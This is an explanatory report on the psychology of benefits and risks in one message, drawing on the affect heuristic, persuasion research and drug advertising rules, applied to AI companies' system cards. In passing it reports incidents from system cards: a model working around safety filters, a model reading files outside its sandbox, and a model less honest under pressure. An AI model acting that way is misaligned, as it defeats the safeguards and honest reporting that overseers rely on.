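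Efendic and colleagues also gave 192 of the British participants information about both risks and benefits. This group was the most like someone who reads a company's benefit narrative and risk disclosure together, but the researchers dropped it from the analysis because it could not be used to test the inverse relationship. The published results therefore come only from people who read one side, whereas the aide reads both. The results also do not measure argument dilution, in which weak points weaken the strong ones listed beside them.

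### Did feelings cause the change?

Neither version of the experiment measured how participants felt about nuclear power, natural gas or preservatives. Efendic and colleagues say they replicated the effect but not its explanation. They did ask the American participants about their general mood, and found a somewhat stronger inverse relationship among those who felt more pleasant. But few participants reported feeling bad, and general mood is different from feelings about nuclear power.

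Finucane and colleagues compare their result to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality makes people judge an unrelated one more favorably. The two ideas overlap heavily, but the affect heuristic doesn't fully explain the halo effect, because a halo can also form without much feeling. The aide might conclude from the protein post that OpenAI's staff are clever and conscientious, and credit them with good safeguards for that reason. Her good impression would then be of the company, and could extend to products that have nothing to do with proteins.

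People may also use the word "risk" more broadly than researchers intend. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, reanalysed 175 people's ratings of 84 products, technologies and activities. Items that gave more personal pleasure or economic benefit received lower risk ratings, even after the analysis accounted for how many deaths people expected each to cause in a year. They concluded that the ratings were "net" judgments of whether something leaves people better or worse off.

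If participants subtract benefits when they rate risk, a lower rating may not be a mistake, because they may be answering whether the risk is worth taking. The American studies in which people were told to ignore benefits found no inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. That fits this account, although those studies differed from the Swedish one in several other ways. The Swedish result shows that the relationship doesn't depend on answering both questions together. It doesn't rule out net ratings, because someone asked only about risk can still subtract the benefits in her head.

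Gregory and Mendelsohn also suggested, based on their finding, that promoters of a hazardous technology might do better to stress its benefits than to insist that its risks are small. That advice would work whether people are confused about the danger or are subtracting the benefits when they rate the risk.

A reader may also have good reasons to infer low risk from high benefit. Useful technologies tend to attract investment, inspectors and experienced operators. The high-benefit text on nuclear power mentioned that it already produced a substantial proportion of American electricity. A reader could reasonably think that such a widely used technology would have been shut down if it were very dangerous. Finucane and colleagues had tried to keep information about risk out of the benefit texts, but the statement about electricity arguably conveyed some.

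The low-benefit text described nuclear power as producing only a small percentage of the nation's electricity. The American participants were rating risk to the country as a whole, and they may have inferred that so little nuclear power could do only limited harm on that scale. That inference would lower judged risk while any bad feeling raised it, and the two effects might cancel out. This could explain why the low-benefit text on nuclear power failed in the original experiment, but not why the one on food preservatives did.

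An exploratory analysis in the replication also fits the idea that people reason from benefits to risks. The change in ratings of the quality the text mentioned partly accounted for the change in ratings of the one it didn't. People could have first decided that nuclear power was more useful and then worked out what this implied about its risks, but the results would look much the same if a single feeling shaped both ratings.

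The last explanation is limited attention. Someone who has just read about oil imports and economic growth may have fewer accidents in mind when she rates the risk. If so, any text that draws her attention away from accidents should lower judged risk, whether it praises the technology or belittles it. The replication gives this some support, since average risk ratings fell after both the high-benefit and the low-benefit texts. If feelings lowered the ratings after the high-benefit texts and raised them by the same amount after the low-benefit ones, the figures would imply that feelings moved the ratings by 0.24 points in each direction and that something else lowered both by 0.38 points. That shared fall could be due to distraction or to the drift that comes from rating twice. Efendic and colleagues also mention later research in which getting people to recall cases of a hazard affected their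 risk judgments more than changing their feelings did.

### Results that would separate the explanations

These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different results if researchers vary the text or the question:

| Explanation | What changes in the reader | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Affect heuristic | She feels better about the technology | A pleasant text with no information about benefits lowers judged risk too |
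| Halo around the company | She thinks better of the company | Good news about an unrelated product lowers judged risk only if the same company makes it |
| Net rating | She counts benefits as part of "risk" | Her risk rating falls, but her estimate of accidents per year does not |
| Reasonable inference | She believes that useful things are better controlled | The effect disappears once she knows the accident record |
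| Limited attention | She thinks of fewer dangers | A dull text of equal length has the same effect, and listing dangers first removes it |

The test for net ratings is the most urgent of these, because its result determines whether there is a mistake to explain. A ten-point rating of "how risky" cannot distinguish the mistaken reader in the earlier worked example from the one who was right to accept the release.

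Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015), in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*, come closest to running that test. In four studies, people made general or specific judgments about hazards ranging from investments to uses of stem cell research. Feelings about a hazard guided the general judgments but not the specific ones. An aide asked how risky a model is may therefore be more open to influence than one asked how often its filters would miss a request for help with a weapon. The result fits both explanations, because a general question leaves more room both for feelings and for weighing benefits against risks.

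Some evidence favours quick reactions over careful inference. In the Australian experiment, the inverse relationship weakened when people had more time, which should not happen if they were reasoning that useful things are better controlled. Skagerlund and colleagues also tested 41 Swedish university students on questions that have a tempting wrong answer. Students who avoided these answers more often tended to show a weaker inverse relationship, even after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. That finding needs to be replicated because the study tested many abilities in few students.

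Tests that change people's feelings directly can be hard to interpret. Efendic and colleagues cite an experiment in which photographs of houses in flooded regions raised perceived risk. The photographs must have been unpleasant, but they also reminded people what a flood does, so either limited attention or the affect heuristic could explain the result. A cleaner test would use pictures unrelated to the hazard.

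Expert readers may also perceive less risk after reading about benefits. Sokolowska and Sleboda found that technical expertise protected people from the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit only for hazards that scientists already understood well, and not for new ones such as stem cell research. The risks of advanced AI are probably closer to those of stem cell research than to those of a familiar industrial hazard. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), AI experts showed the inverse relationship just as the public did. Perceived risk also had less influence on the experts' overall valuation of AI than on the public's, possibly because familiarity had made the risks seem smaller. The survey did not vary what participants read, so it cannot show that a benefit narrative would sway an expert.

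### Judging a technology and judging a company

Participants in all of these studies judged an activity or a technology, not how well a particular company controlled the danger. The low-risk text on nuclear power did mention safeguards, including federal regulators at every plant and reactors built to resist accidents. But Finucane and colleagues used these only to change people's judgments, and then asked the students to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, not the competence of the regulators or the firms that ran the plants.

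A lower risk rating after a high-benefit text does not measure the participant's opinion of the operators. She might decide that nuclear power is fairly safe as a technology and still want a careless operator to lose its licence. The experiments also never described both a well-run plant and a badly run one, so they cannot show whether reading about benefits makes people worse at telling the two apart.

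## When does admitting risks make a company more trusted?

A risk disclosure can also make a benefit narrative more convincing. The legislator's aide may reason that if OpenAI admits its models' weaker resistance to jailbreaks, it probably hasn't exaggerated its protein results, and she may think better of its safety practice too. The affect heuristic predicts no such gain, because the admission is unpleasant news about the technology, which could lower her opinion of the product even as her opinion of the company rises.

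Researchers who study persuasion call a message that admits points against its own case a two-sided message. A one-sided message leaves those points out.

### Why an admission can persuade

The usual explanation comes from attribution theory, which concerns how people infer the causes of what others do and say. *When transparency pays off* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and Strano) gives the example of someone who praises a car. A listener will probably conclude that the car is good. If she then learns that the speaker is trying to sell it, she has another explanation for the praise and gives it less weight. But if he admits that a competitor's car is better in some respect, the admission is harder to explain by his wish to make a sale, so she trusts the rest of what he says more.

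In three experiments, Hernandez and colleagues found that two-sided advertisements increased intention to buy, but only among consumers who were sceptical of advertising. These consumers trusted the two-sided advertisements as much as less sceptical consumers did. The less sceptical consumers trusted one-sided and two-sided advertisements equally.

AI companies may therefore have a lot to gain from candour, since so few Americans trust them. But the experiments compared advertisements with and without an admission, not honest companies with dishonest ones. They show that sceptical readers respond to an admission, but not whether those readers can tell when it is sincere.

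The explanation also implies that an admission should earn less credit when the law requires it. A reader who knows that California's SB 53 requires a summary of catastrophic risks can attribute the summary to the law rather than to the company's honesty.

### Admitting an objection and answering it

A company can admit a weakness with or without answering it. "Our model resists jailbreaks less well than the last one" is an unanswered admission. The company answers it by adding that it has changed what the model refuses and reporting tests of the change. Researchers call unanswered admissions nonrefutational and answered ones refutational.

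*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of experiments comparing these messages with one-sided ones. Messages that answered objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08 across 42 studies, while those that only mentioned objections were less persuasive, with an average correlation of −0.05 across 65 studies.

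Both effects are small. If the two versions of a message persuaded half of their readers overall, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that the version with answers persuaded 54% and the one-sided version 46%. A correlation of −0.05 would mean that the version with unanswered admissions persuaded 47.5% and the one-sided version 52.5%.

Allen, Hale and colleagues (1990) had earlier found the same order in *Testing a model of message sidedness*. Messages that raised objections and answered them persuaded best, followed by one-sided messages, then messages that admitted objections without answering them. They used 17 different messages, so the result is less likely to have depended on the wording of any one of them.

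The effect also depends on the subject of the message. In O'Keefe's analysis, admissions that the message did not rebut made consumer advertisers more credible but did not change how persuasive their advertisements were. On other topics, such admissions did not increase credibility, and they reduced persuasion. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis, which covered only advertising, found more favourable results for two-sided messages, with gains in credibility, attitudes to the brand and intentions to buy.

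A customer probably reads a launch post as an advertisement, while the aide reads a system card as evidence on a policy question. If O'Keefe's pattern holds for AI, admitting a risk without answering it would make the company more credible to the customer but could make it less persuasive to the aide. To persuade the aide, the company would do better to follow each risk with a safeguard, as system cards often do. When Anthropic reported that its model had worked around safety filters, for example, it added that the model was trying to finish the user's task.

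These averages are a poor guide to any particular document. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed the 1999 data without separating answered from unanswered objections. The average correlation over 107 comparisons was −0.002, as expected when two opposite effects cancel out. The 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a similar new study would probably fall, ran from −0.28 to 0.27. On the same scale as before, a new study could plausibly find a 64% to 36% split in favour of either version.

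Adding conditions did not help much. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 93 average effects that each applied under one further condition, such as a particular type of audience, for this and other choices in writing messages. In 90 cases, the prediction interval still included effects in both directions. (They left out Eisend's analysis because its list of results included several from the same participants.)

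An answer to an objection can also persuade readers without being a good answer. According to O'Keefe's summary, strong arguments gain a larger advantage over weak ones when people examine a message closely. An aide who skims a system card may credit a vague assurance almost as much as a well-tested safeguard, and reading more carefully should help her tell them apart.

### Small flaws, early confessions and conflicts of interest

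A minor drawback can sometimes make a product more attractive. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012) gave some people an entirely favourable description of a product and others the same description with a small flaw added, such as hiking boots coming in only two colours. The flaw increased liking when it followed the good points and people were putting little effort into the judgment. They argue that the good points have already made an impression by then, and a trivial drawback draws attention to how good they are.

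A launch post that lists achievements and then mentions a modest limitation uses the same order as in the experiment, and a busy customer may well read it with little effort. But a finding that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is a serious flaw, and the specialists who study system cards read carefully. The experiment gives no reason to expect such a disclosure to make a model more attractive to them.

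An admission can also soften bad news that would have come out anyway. Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when they reveal damaging facts about their own client before the other side can. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993) tested this with simulated trials. In a criminal case, 257 students received one of three versions: the damaging evidence was absent, the prosecutor introduced it, or the defence lawyer introduced it and the prosecutor then repeated it. Another 148 students heard a civil case with a similar design. In both cases, the evidence did less harm when the side it damaged revealed it first, apparently because that side had become more credible.

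Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) later found that the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used it on them. Readers might react the same way if a journalist points out that a company announced a failure just before outsiders could report it.

The sandbox incident in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 resembles stolen thunder, because Anthropic itself reported what an external tester had seen. Readers may judge the incident more mildly than if the tester had announced it first. Early disclosure is some evidence of the company's honesty, but it doesn't make it less serious that the model read files outside the sandbox.

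Admitting a conflict of interest, unlike admitting a flaw, gives the audience a reason to doubt everything else the speaker says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether such a disclosure protects people. Participants estimated the value of coins in jars they had seen only briefly and from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

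Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 when their conflict was secret and about $24 when participants knew of it. Participants discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate was about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was secret. The researchers suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and also expected participants to discount what they said.

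Later work shows that this outcome is not inevitable. When Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, and so gave less biased advice. An AI company can't easily avoid a financial interest in its own models, but it can hire outsiders to test them.

In many settings, admitting a commercial motive reduces trust. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* combined 61 papers on labels that identify content a company has paid for. The labels reduced credibility, made attitudes to the brand less favourable, and increased resistance to the message.

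Dario Amodei wrote in an essay about AI's benefits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they list those benefits. This remark comes close to disclosing a conflict of interest. It may make readers more cautious about the rest of the essay, as sponsorship labels do, or less cautious if they take it as a sign of unusual honesty. The experiments on coins and sponsorship cannot show which response is more common, because neither involved an executive reflecting on his own motives.

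### Two experiments on AI companies

In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to grade their trust in imaginary AI companies. Each description contained five statements, and each statement had three possible levels. Each participant graded 40 descriptions, but only the last 27 counted. This design lets researchers estimate how much each statement adds to trust while the others vary.

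A company with the worst level on every attribute scored about 2.9. The table gives the gains over that baseline for most of the better levels.

| Description of the company | Gain in trust (points) |
|---|---|
| Gives full explanations of how its AI works | 1.82 |
| Gives selective explanations | 0.87 |
| Envisions benefits for society and takes customers' feedback into account | 1.52 |
| Envisions benefits for society but ignores customers' feedback | 0.69 |
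| Follows international standards for its industry | 0.62 |
| Follows national standards | 0.47 |
| Makes technology that works in a variety of complex environments | 0.14 |

Prissé and colleagues conclude that transparency and benevolence matter most for trust. But their "transparency" means explaining how the technology works, and none of the statements admitted a risk. Participants saw no actual explanation, only a sentence saying that the company provides them. That sentence counted almost three times as much as following international standards, so a company could gain most of this trust by describing itself as open.

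The benevolence results are more directly relevant to benefit narratives. A company that envisioned benefits but ignored feedback scored 0.69 points higher on trust than one that neither envisioned benefits nor considered feedback, so merely saying it had thought about the good its technology could do was enough to raise trust. Taking feedback into account added about 0.8 points more. Companies that combined the top level of benevolence with full explanations scored about 0.4 points higher than the separate gains would predict. Prissé and colleagues interpret this as trust in a company whose actions support its official message.

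That is some evidence that good intentions and openness reinforce each other, but the study measured general trust in the company rather than judgments of how well it tested its models or guarded against misuse. External standards come closest to evidence of safety practice, but participants gave them much less weight than explanations or benevolence.

In *The responsibility to inform* (2026), Xu and Dong tested actual admissions, but combined them with other information. They wrote two blog posts for an invented company, BrightPathAI, and showed one of the two to each of 270 people in the United States and 275 in China. One post praised the product's benefits in vague, promotional language. The other described the training data, an independent ethics board and ways to appeal, discussed known limitations frankly, and linked to user forums. They then measured readiness to engage with the product,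 which included understanding its purpose, feeling able to use it and being willing to try it.

Among the Americans, the candid post increased readiness by 0.97 points on a seven-point scale through readers' impressions of the company's openness. Most of this came from the impression that the company gave substantial information (0.55) or held itself accountable (0.26). Once the analysis accounted for these impressions, the candid post lowered readiness by 0.31, leaving a net gain of about 0.66. The frank discussion of limitations may explain the loss, but the experiment cannot confirm this because the posts differed in many ways. In China, the gain through impressions of openness was 1.56, and the remaining loss of 0.14 was not statistically significant.

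For the same reason, nobody can tell from this study how much of the gain came from admitting limitations and how much from the ethics board. Greater readiness to use the chatbot may also be reasonable, since someone who knows a product's limits is better prepared to use it. Being ready to use a chatbot is different from judging its developer's safeguards to be adequate.

American readers rated the transparency of the company's communication at an average of 5.86 out of 7 for the candid post and 4.54 for the promotional one. Less encouragingly, the promotional post still scored above the middle of the scale, so many readers apparently found a post with no details fairly open when they had nothing to compare it with.

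### Are warnings of catastrophe advertising?

Some critics think AI companies benefit even from their most alarming warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this charge. The editors of *Nature* argued in 2023 that talk of doomsday encourages investment in AI companies and weakens calls for regulation. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote that companies use the subject to present themselves as focused on safety and to draw attention away from harms they already cause. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.

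These critics describe different effects. A warning might make the product look powerful, make the company look responsible, or shift attention to another topic. Only the first two would make the warning work as an advertisement.

A warning can make a product look powerful when the danger and the benefit come from the same ability. Bohner and colleagues (2003) found that admitting a drawback in a restaurant advertisement could help when the drawback implied an advantage, as being small implies being cosy, provided that readers had enough time to make the connection. Similarly, a reader who learns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon may infer that the model is good at biology.

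Other disclosures are hard to read as boasts about a model's abilities. One example is Anthropic's report that Fable 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, though the admission could still make the company look candid. The criticism that warnings advertise power therefore fits general predictions of catastrophe and reports of dangerous abilities better than reports of failed tests.

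Swoboda and colleagues reply that there is no evidence that warnings caused the rise in generative AI funding, which grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the faster development that followed made more people worry. They also point out that many people who warn of extinction, including academics and members of civil society groups, don't share the executives' financial interests.

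This reply addresses investment better than reputation, because a warning could make a company look more responsible without attracting any investment. To test this, researchers would have to show readers the same launch post with and without a warning, then ask separately about the model's abilities and the company's safeguards.

Warnings can also hurt a company in ways that ordinary advertisements do not. A company that describes how its product could contribute to a catastrophe gives legislators a reason to regulate it. If the harm occurs, the warning may help a plaintiff argue that the company foresaw it. Critics can answer that a large company may accept rules about distant catastrophes if they replace rules about present harms, or if smaller rivals would find them harder to meet. Even so, these drawbacks make it less plausible that companies issue warnings only as advertising.

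Whatever the company's motive, a reader can reasonably trust it more after a truthful admission if developers with strong safety practices are more likely than others to admit their failures. She also has to count the failure itself against the company.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all developers have strong safety practices. Serious test failures occur at 40% of the strong developers and 80% of the weak ones. Of the developers that have a failure, 60% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones publish it. Then 24% of each group publish a failure (0.4 × 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.3), so a reader who learns of one should still put the chance that the developer is strong at 50%. If she credits the developer's candour but overlooks that failures are more common at weak developers, she will raise her estimate to 67%.

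How much credit she should give an admission also depends on what other companies do. If weak developers notice that admitting failures earns trust and start to publish 60% of theirs too, 48% of weak developers will publish one, compared with 24% of strong developers, and her estimate should fall to 33%. It should fall to the same figure if a law makes every developer publish its failures, because she then learns from an admission only that the failure happened.

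## What has drug advertising shown about benefits and risks in one message?

Since the 1960s, American law has required prescription drug advertisements, with few exceptions, to describe the drug's risks as well as its benefits. Researchers have therefore had decades to study how people respond to both in one message. Most of the evidence is American because New Zealand is the only other developed country that lets companies advertise prescription drugs directly to the public, according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026).

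### Fair balance and the major statement

Since 1962, the law has required prescription drug advertisements to summarise the drug's effectiveness, side effects and contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take it). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces this law. According to the FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023), the first regulations required companies to place the risks close to the claims about effectiveness and to give both the same relative prominence, taking account of typography, layout and contrast.

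Drug advertising regulations require a "fair balance" between benefits and risks. According to omb.report's *Prescription-drug advertisements*, an advertisement can fail by covering effectiveness in greater "scope, depth, or detail" without a fair summary of the risks. The FDA judges the net impression of the whole advertisement, including where the risks appear and how the company frames them, rather than applying a fixed ratio of words or seconds.

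Broadcast advertisements have their own rules, because reading out every known risk would take longer than a commercial lasts. The company must have the drug's main risks read aloud in a passage called the major statement. It must also give the full summary, unless it makes "adequate provision" for people to get the drug's official labelling elsewhere. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates this option to 1969. Television advertising became practical only in 1997, when the FDA explained that companies could meet the requirement by directing viewers to a website, a toll-free number, a print advertisement and their doctors.

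In 2007 Congress added that the major statement must be clear, conspicuous and neutral. The FDA took until 2023 to define those words, drawing partly on the disclosure standards of other agencies, including the one that regulates financial markets. Its rule leaves the content of the major statement alone and sets five standards for its presentation:

- The language is easy for consumers to understand.
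- The speech is at least as easy to follow as the rest of the advertisement, in volume, articulation and pacing.
- On television, the risks appear as text at the same time as viewers hear them.
- That text is easy to read.
- No sounds or images during the statement are likely to interfere with understanding it.

One member of the public asked the FDA to ban companies from putting the major statement in the middle of an ad, where it could be "bookended by benefit information". The agency declined to require a particular position and said it already considers placement when it assesses fair balance. So even these rules don't specify whether benefits or risks should come first.

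In practice, the balance often favours benefits. *Fair Balance and Adequate Provision in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Online Banner Advertisements* reviews earlier research on television and print. In one study, audiences had a third less time to absorb the risks than the benefits, and 83% of the advertisements presented the risks in one continuous block. Another study found television advertisements fairly balanced, but it had counted statements. An advertisement with ten benefits in 30 seconds and ten risks in 20 would pass a count and fail a stopwatch. (The page shares given earlier for Anthropic's documents have a similar weakness, since a page can hold one finding or twenty.)

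The rules may also reassure people more than they should. The FDA cites research in which some consumers wrongly believed that companies cannot advertise drugs with serious side effects, so seeing a drug advertised would suggest to them that it is safe.

### The plan to end adequate provision

The Trump administration wants broadcast advertisements to carry the full summary of risks. In September 2025 HHS, the FDA's parent department, called adequate provision a "loophole" created in 1997 that lets companies hide safety information elsewhere. But the option had been in the regulations since 1969, and the 1997 guidance explained it. HHS also promised stricter enforcement, noting that the FDA's enforcement letters had fallen from more than 130 a year in the late 1990s to three in 2023.

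The government's regulatory agenda lists a proposed rule for December 2026. The public would then typically have 60 to 90 days to comment before the FDA could make the rule final. On 11 November the rule was still in its early stages, according to *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (Zywicki, 2026), an opinion piece against it. Until a final rule takes effect, companies can keep sending viewers elsewhere for the details.

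Opponents think the change would end most TV drug ads because the full summary can run to several pages. Axios reported in July that the administration denies the change amounts to a ban. But Zywicki quotes the FDA itself as expecting "a decrease or cessation of product advertising".

The other dispute is about whether viewers would learn more. HHS argues that patients cannot make an informed decision without knowing the full risks. *Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein, 2026) points out that the FDA once gave the opposite advice about print advertisements for consumers, recommending that they focus on the most important risks "rather than an exhaustive list". Levy and Wasserstein, who are lawyers in the field, see no reason why viewers would cope better with a long list than readers, who can take their time.

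### Why a longer list of risks can seem milder

*The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments, with 3,059 American participants, that compared lists of serious side effects with lists that also included minor ones. The longer lists made the side effects seem less severe overall, an effect psychologists call argument dilution.

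The proposed explanation is that people average when they should add. Suppose a drug can cause strokes and suicidal thoughts, which a reader rates at 9 out of 10 for severity, and also dry mouth and headaches, which she rates at 2. The totals and averages move in opposite directions:

| Side effects listed | Sum of ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke, suicidal thoughts | 18 | 9 |
| Stroke, suicidal thoughts, dry mouth, headache | 22 | 5.5 |

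When minor side effects are added to a list that includes stroke, readers who add up the severity of the side effects find the longer list worse. Readers who average the severity find it much milder, even though the drug can still cause a stroke.

The largest experiment used a real radio-style recording for Cymbalta, an antidepressant. Half of the 804 participants heard the full 78-second recording, and the others heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects. People who heard the full version rated the side effects 0.17 standard deviations less severe.

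People who heard the full version recalled an average of 3.18 major side effects, against 2.78 for those who heard the shorter version, so they had not simply stopped listening. Sivanathan and Kakkar found that people who remembered more major side effects also judged the drug's side effects more severe, but only among those who heard the shorter version. A viewer can evidently remember a serious warning without giving it much weight, so a test of memory alone would miss the problem.

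The other experiments used written material. Adding two minor side effects to two major ones in an advertisement for the sleeping pill Lunesta lowered judged severity by 0.25 standard deviations. The drop was 0.30 for Concerta, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, in a text that placed the side effects between statements about benefits. Across all six experiments, the drop averaged 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.366). If the ratings followed a bell curve, there would be about a 58% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw only the major side effects would give a higher severity rating than one who saw the full list, compared with 50% if the minor side effects made no difference.

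That is much less than equal averaging would produce. For Abilify, which the experiment presented as a treatment for depression, the average rating fell only from 5.74 to 5.33. Perhaps people average but give minor risks less weight. If w is the weight of a minor risk relative to a major one, the invented drug's average severity is:

(9 + 9 + 2w + 2w) / (2 + 2w)

With w at 1, this is 5.5. With w at 0.25, it is 7.6, and as w approaches zero it returns to 9.

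To make the minor risks count for less, Sivanathan and Kakkar printed the major side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. Participants rated severity about the same as people who had seen only the major side effects. The result fits the averaging account, but red type may be alarming in itself. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed a group that saw only the major side effects, in red.

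Current rules require companies to summarise all of a drug's risks in print advertisements but not to highlight the severe ones, according to Markell, Odouard and colleagues (2024) in *Consumer Perceptions of Safety Information in Direct-to-Consumer Print Advertisements for Alzheimer Drugs*.

It is also uncertain whether the milder ratings were mistakes. Someone asked how severe a drug's side effects are might reasonably describe a typical one, and adding headaches to the list does make the typical side effect milder. The Concerta experiment partly answers this objection, because participants also rated how safe the drug would be to take, and the effect was no smaller. But a reader could sensibly judge the drug safer too, because a list that includes even dry mouth looks complete, whereas a list of two grave dangers may leave her wondering what else there is.

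The claim that dilution makes drugs easier to sell has weaker support. In at least three of the experiments, the longer list had no significant direct effect on how attractive people found the drug. People who judged the side effects milder did tend to find the drug more attractive, and Sivanathan and Kakkar infer that dilution increased the drug's appeal by making its side effects seem milder. But they did not randomly assign those severity judgments, so a general trust in medicines could explain both the milder judgments and the greater appeal.

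In these experiments, minor risks diluted the warning about serious ones. Both groups in each experiment saw the same benefits, including in the Concerta text, so the results cannot show whether benefits also weaken a warning. The results suggest that a long list of trivial findings in a system card might make a serious one seem less serious. They give no direct reason to think that OpenAI's protein post would make the jailbreak results seem less serious to the aide.

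### Pleasant pictures during the warning

Drug commercials often show happy, active people while a voice lists the side effects. If feelings guide judgments of risk, those pictures could undermine the warning. The FDA's *Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Distraction on Consumer Understanding* (2011) comes close to testing this.

About 2,000 people over 40, half of them diagnosed with high blood pressure, watched a 75-second advertisement for Zintria, an invented drug for the condition, among other commercials. The researchers varied what appeared on screen during the major statement of the drug's risks, including how positive the images were and whether text repeated the spoken risks.

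Text that matched the spoken warning improved understanding of the risks without reducing understanding of the benefits. More positive images had some effect on feelings towards the drug, but the researchers detected no effect on understanding of the risks. They also did not find the expected effects from simple animations or bulleted text that fitted or contradicted the warning.

The researchers cautioned that participants may not have seen a clear difference in emotional tone between the versions. If the "very positive" images seemed hardly more cheerful than the others, the experiment was a weak test of how cheerful images affect viewers. The FDA's 2023 rule still forbids images and sounds that are likely to interfere with the major statement. The agency based that standard on a larger body of research, including work on scene changes and music, and on the ordinary experience of having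 several things compete for one's attention.

This experiment measured comprehension, so even a perfect version would leave the affect heuristic largely untested. A viewer may correctly report that a drug can cause fainting and still feel that the danger is slight. In the Cymbalta results, memory and judged severity moved in opposite directions, so we can't infer how much a warning worried people from whether they understood it.

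Another test in the FDA's *Completed Research Projects* did measure perceived risk. It compared animated drug commercials with live-action and rotoscoped ones (rotoscoping is drawing over filmed footage). People viewed the animated commercials more negatively but did not perceive the drug's risks or benefits differently. If any bad feeling raised perceived risk, the animated versions should have made the drug seem more dangerous. But people may have disliked the cartoon rather than the drug, and the affect heuristic concerns feelings about the thing being judged.

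### Shorter lists and links

The dilution experiments suggest leaving out minor risks. Mezher (2017), in *DTC Drug Ads*, reported that the FDA was considering a similar approach for broadcast advertisements. The advertisements would name only risks that were severe, serious or actionable (meaning the patient could do something about them), and would add that the drug had other risks. The FDA's research had suggested that long lists of risks might make people remember and understand less.

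A notice that some risks have been left out is useful because a short list could otherwise look complete. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide which risks to leave out, and a side effect that is minor for most people, such as drowsiness, is serious for a lorry driver.

A later FDA experiment on print advertisements had more favourable results for long lists. It compared short and long risk sections, with and without a separate page summarising the risks, for drugs treating overactive bladder and rheumatoid arthritis. People spent more time on advertisements with either the long section or the extra page, and sometimes recalled more risks, but having both made no further difference. HHS and its critics could therefore both be partly right, since people may learn about more risks from a fuller list and still worry less about the worst ones.

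*Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* reports a related result from a randomised trial of 311 women, who read one of three texts about a drug used for abortion. Average comprehension scores were 5.40 for the FDA's text, 5.50 for a vendor's and 6.34 for one limited to the facts most critical to a decision. Participants found the FDA's text and the limited one equally readable, so plainer prose probably doesn't explain the difference in their scores, and choosing the right facts seems to have helped.

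Another way to shorten a message is to replace the risks with a link. The FDA tested this in four experiments on online promotions with very little space, such as search advertisements and Twitter posts. Some versions stated an important risk, while others only linked to a page of risk information. Participants first saw the promotion as part of a page, without being told to pay attention to it, and few clicked the link. They were more likely to recognise the important risk if the promotion itself had stated it.

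When the researchers then asked participants to look closely, people who had already read about one risk could be less likely to click for the rest, perhaps because they assumed they now knew what mattered. A short warning can thus inform the many people who would never click, but it can also keep some of the few who would have clicked from reading about the other risks.

The same experiments also varied whether the linked page described the drug's benefits as well as its risks. Of the drug studies here, this comes closest to adding a benefit narrative to a risk disclosure while keeping the risks the same. Adding the benefits helped people recognise them in all four experiments, and in three of the four it didn't harm recognition of the risks or perceptions of how risky the drug was. That is evidence against a strong general effect of pairing, at least on a short page, but it doesn't rule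 out a small one. Because the page stated a migraine drug's benefit plainly, the experiments also don't rule out an effect that depends on a vivid story about a cure.

People may mix up benefits and risks in memory even when they appear in separate messages. The FDA studied advertisements that describe a disease without promoting a drug, which companies sometimes run alongside ordinary drug commercials. In an experiment with 2,190 adults who had experienced asthma or its symptoms, seeing an asthma awareness message led people to confuse its content with the benefits and risks of the promoted drug, regardless of how similar the two messages were or how close together they appeared. In a second experiment, which followed 1,621 people over time, participants were more confused about benefits when the messages looked alike and more confused about risks when the messages appeared closer together.

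### The drug facts box

Drug advertisements rarely let people compare benefits and risks directly. According to *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, few give numbers for benefits, and those that do use formats that exaggerate the benefits. Harms appear in long lists that obscure how often each one happens. A drug facts box instead uses a one-page table to show the chance of each main benefit and harm with and without the drug.

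In an invented example, 3 in 100 people have a heart attack over five years without a drug and 2 in 100 with it, while muscle pain affects 5 in 100 without it and 7 in 100 with it. An advertiser could truthfully say that the drug cuts heart attacks by a third and may cause muscle pain. A reader given a drug facts box, which lists all four rates, can see that for every 100 people who take the drug, one avoids a heart attack and two more get muscle pain, and she may still decide that the drug is worth taking.

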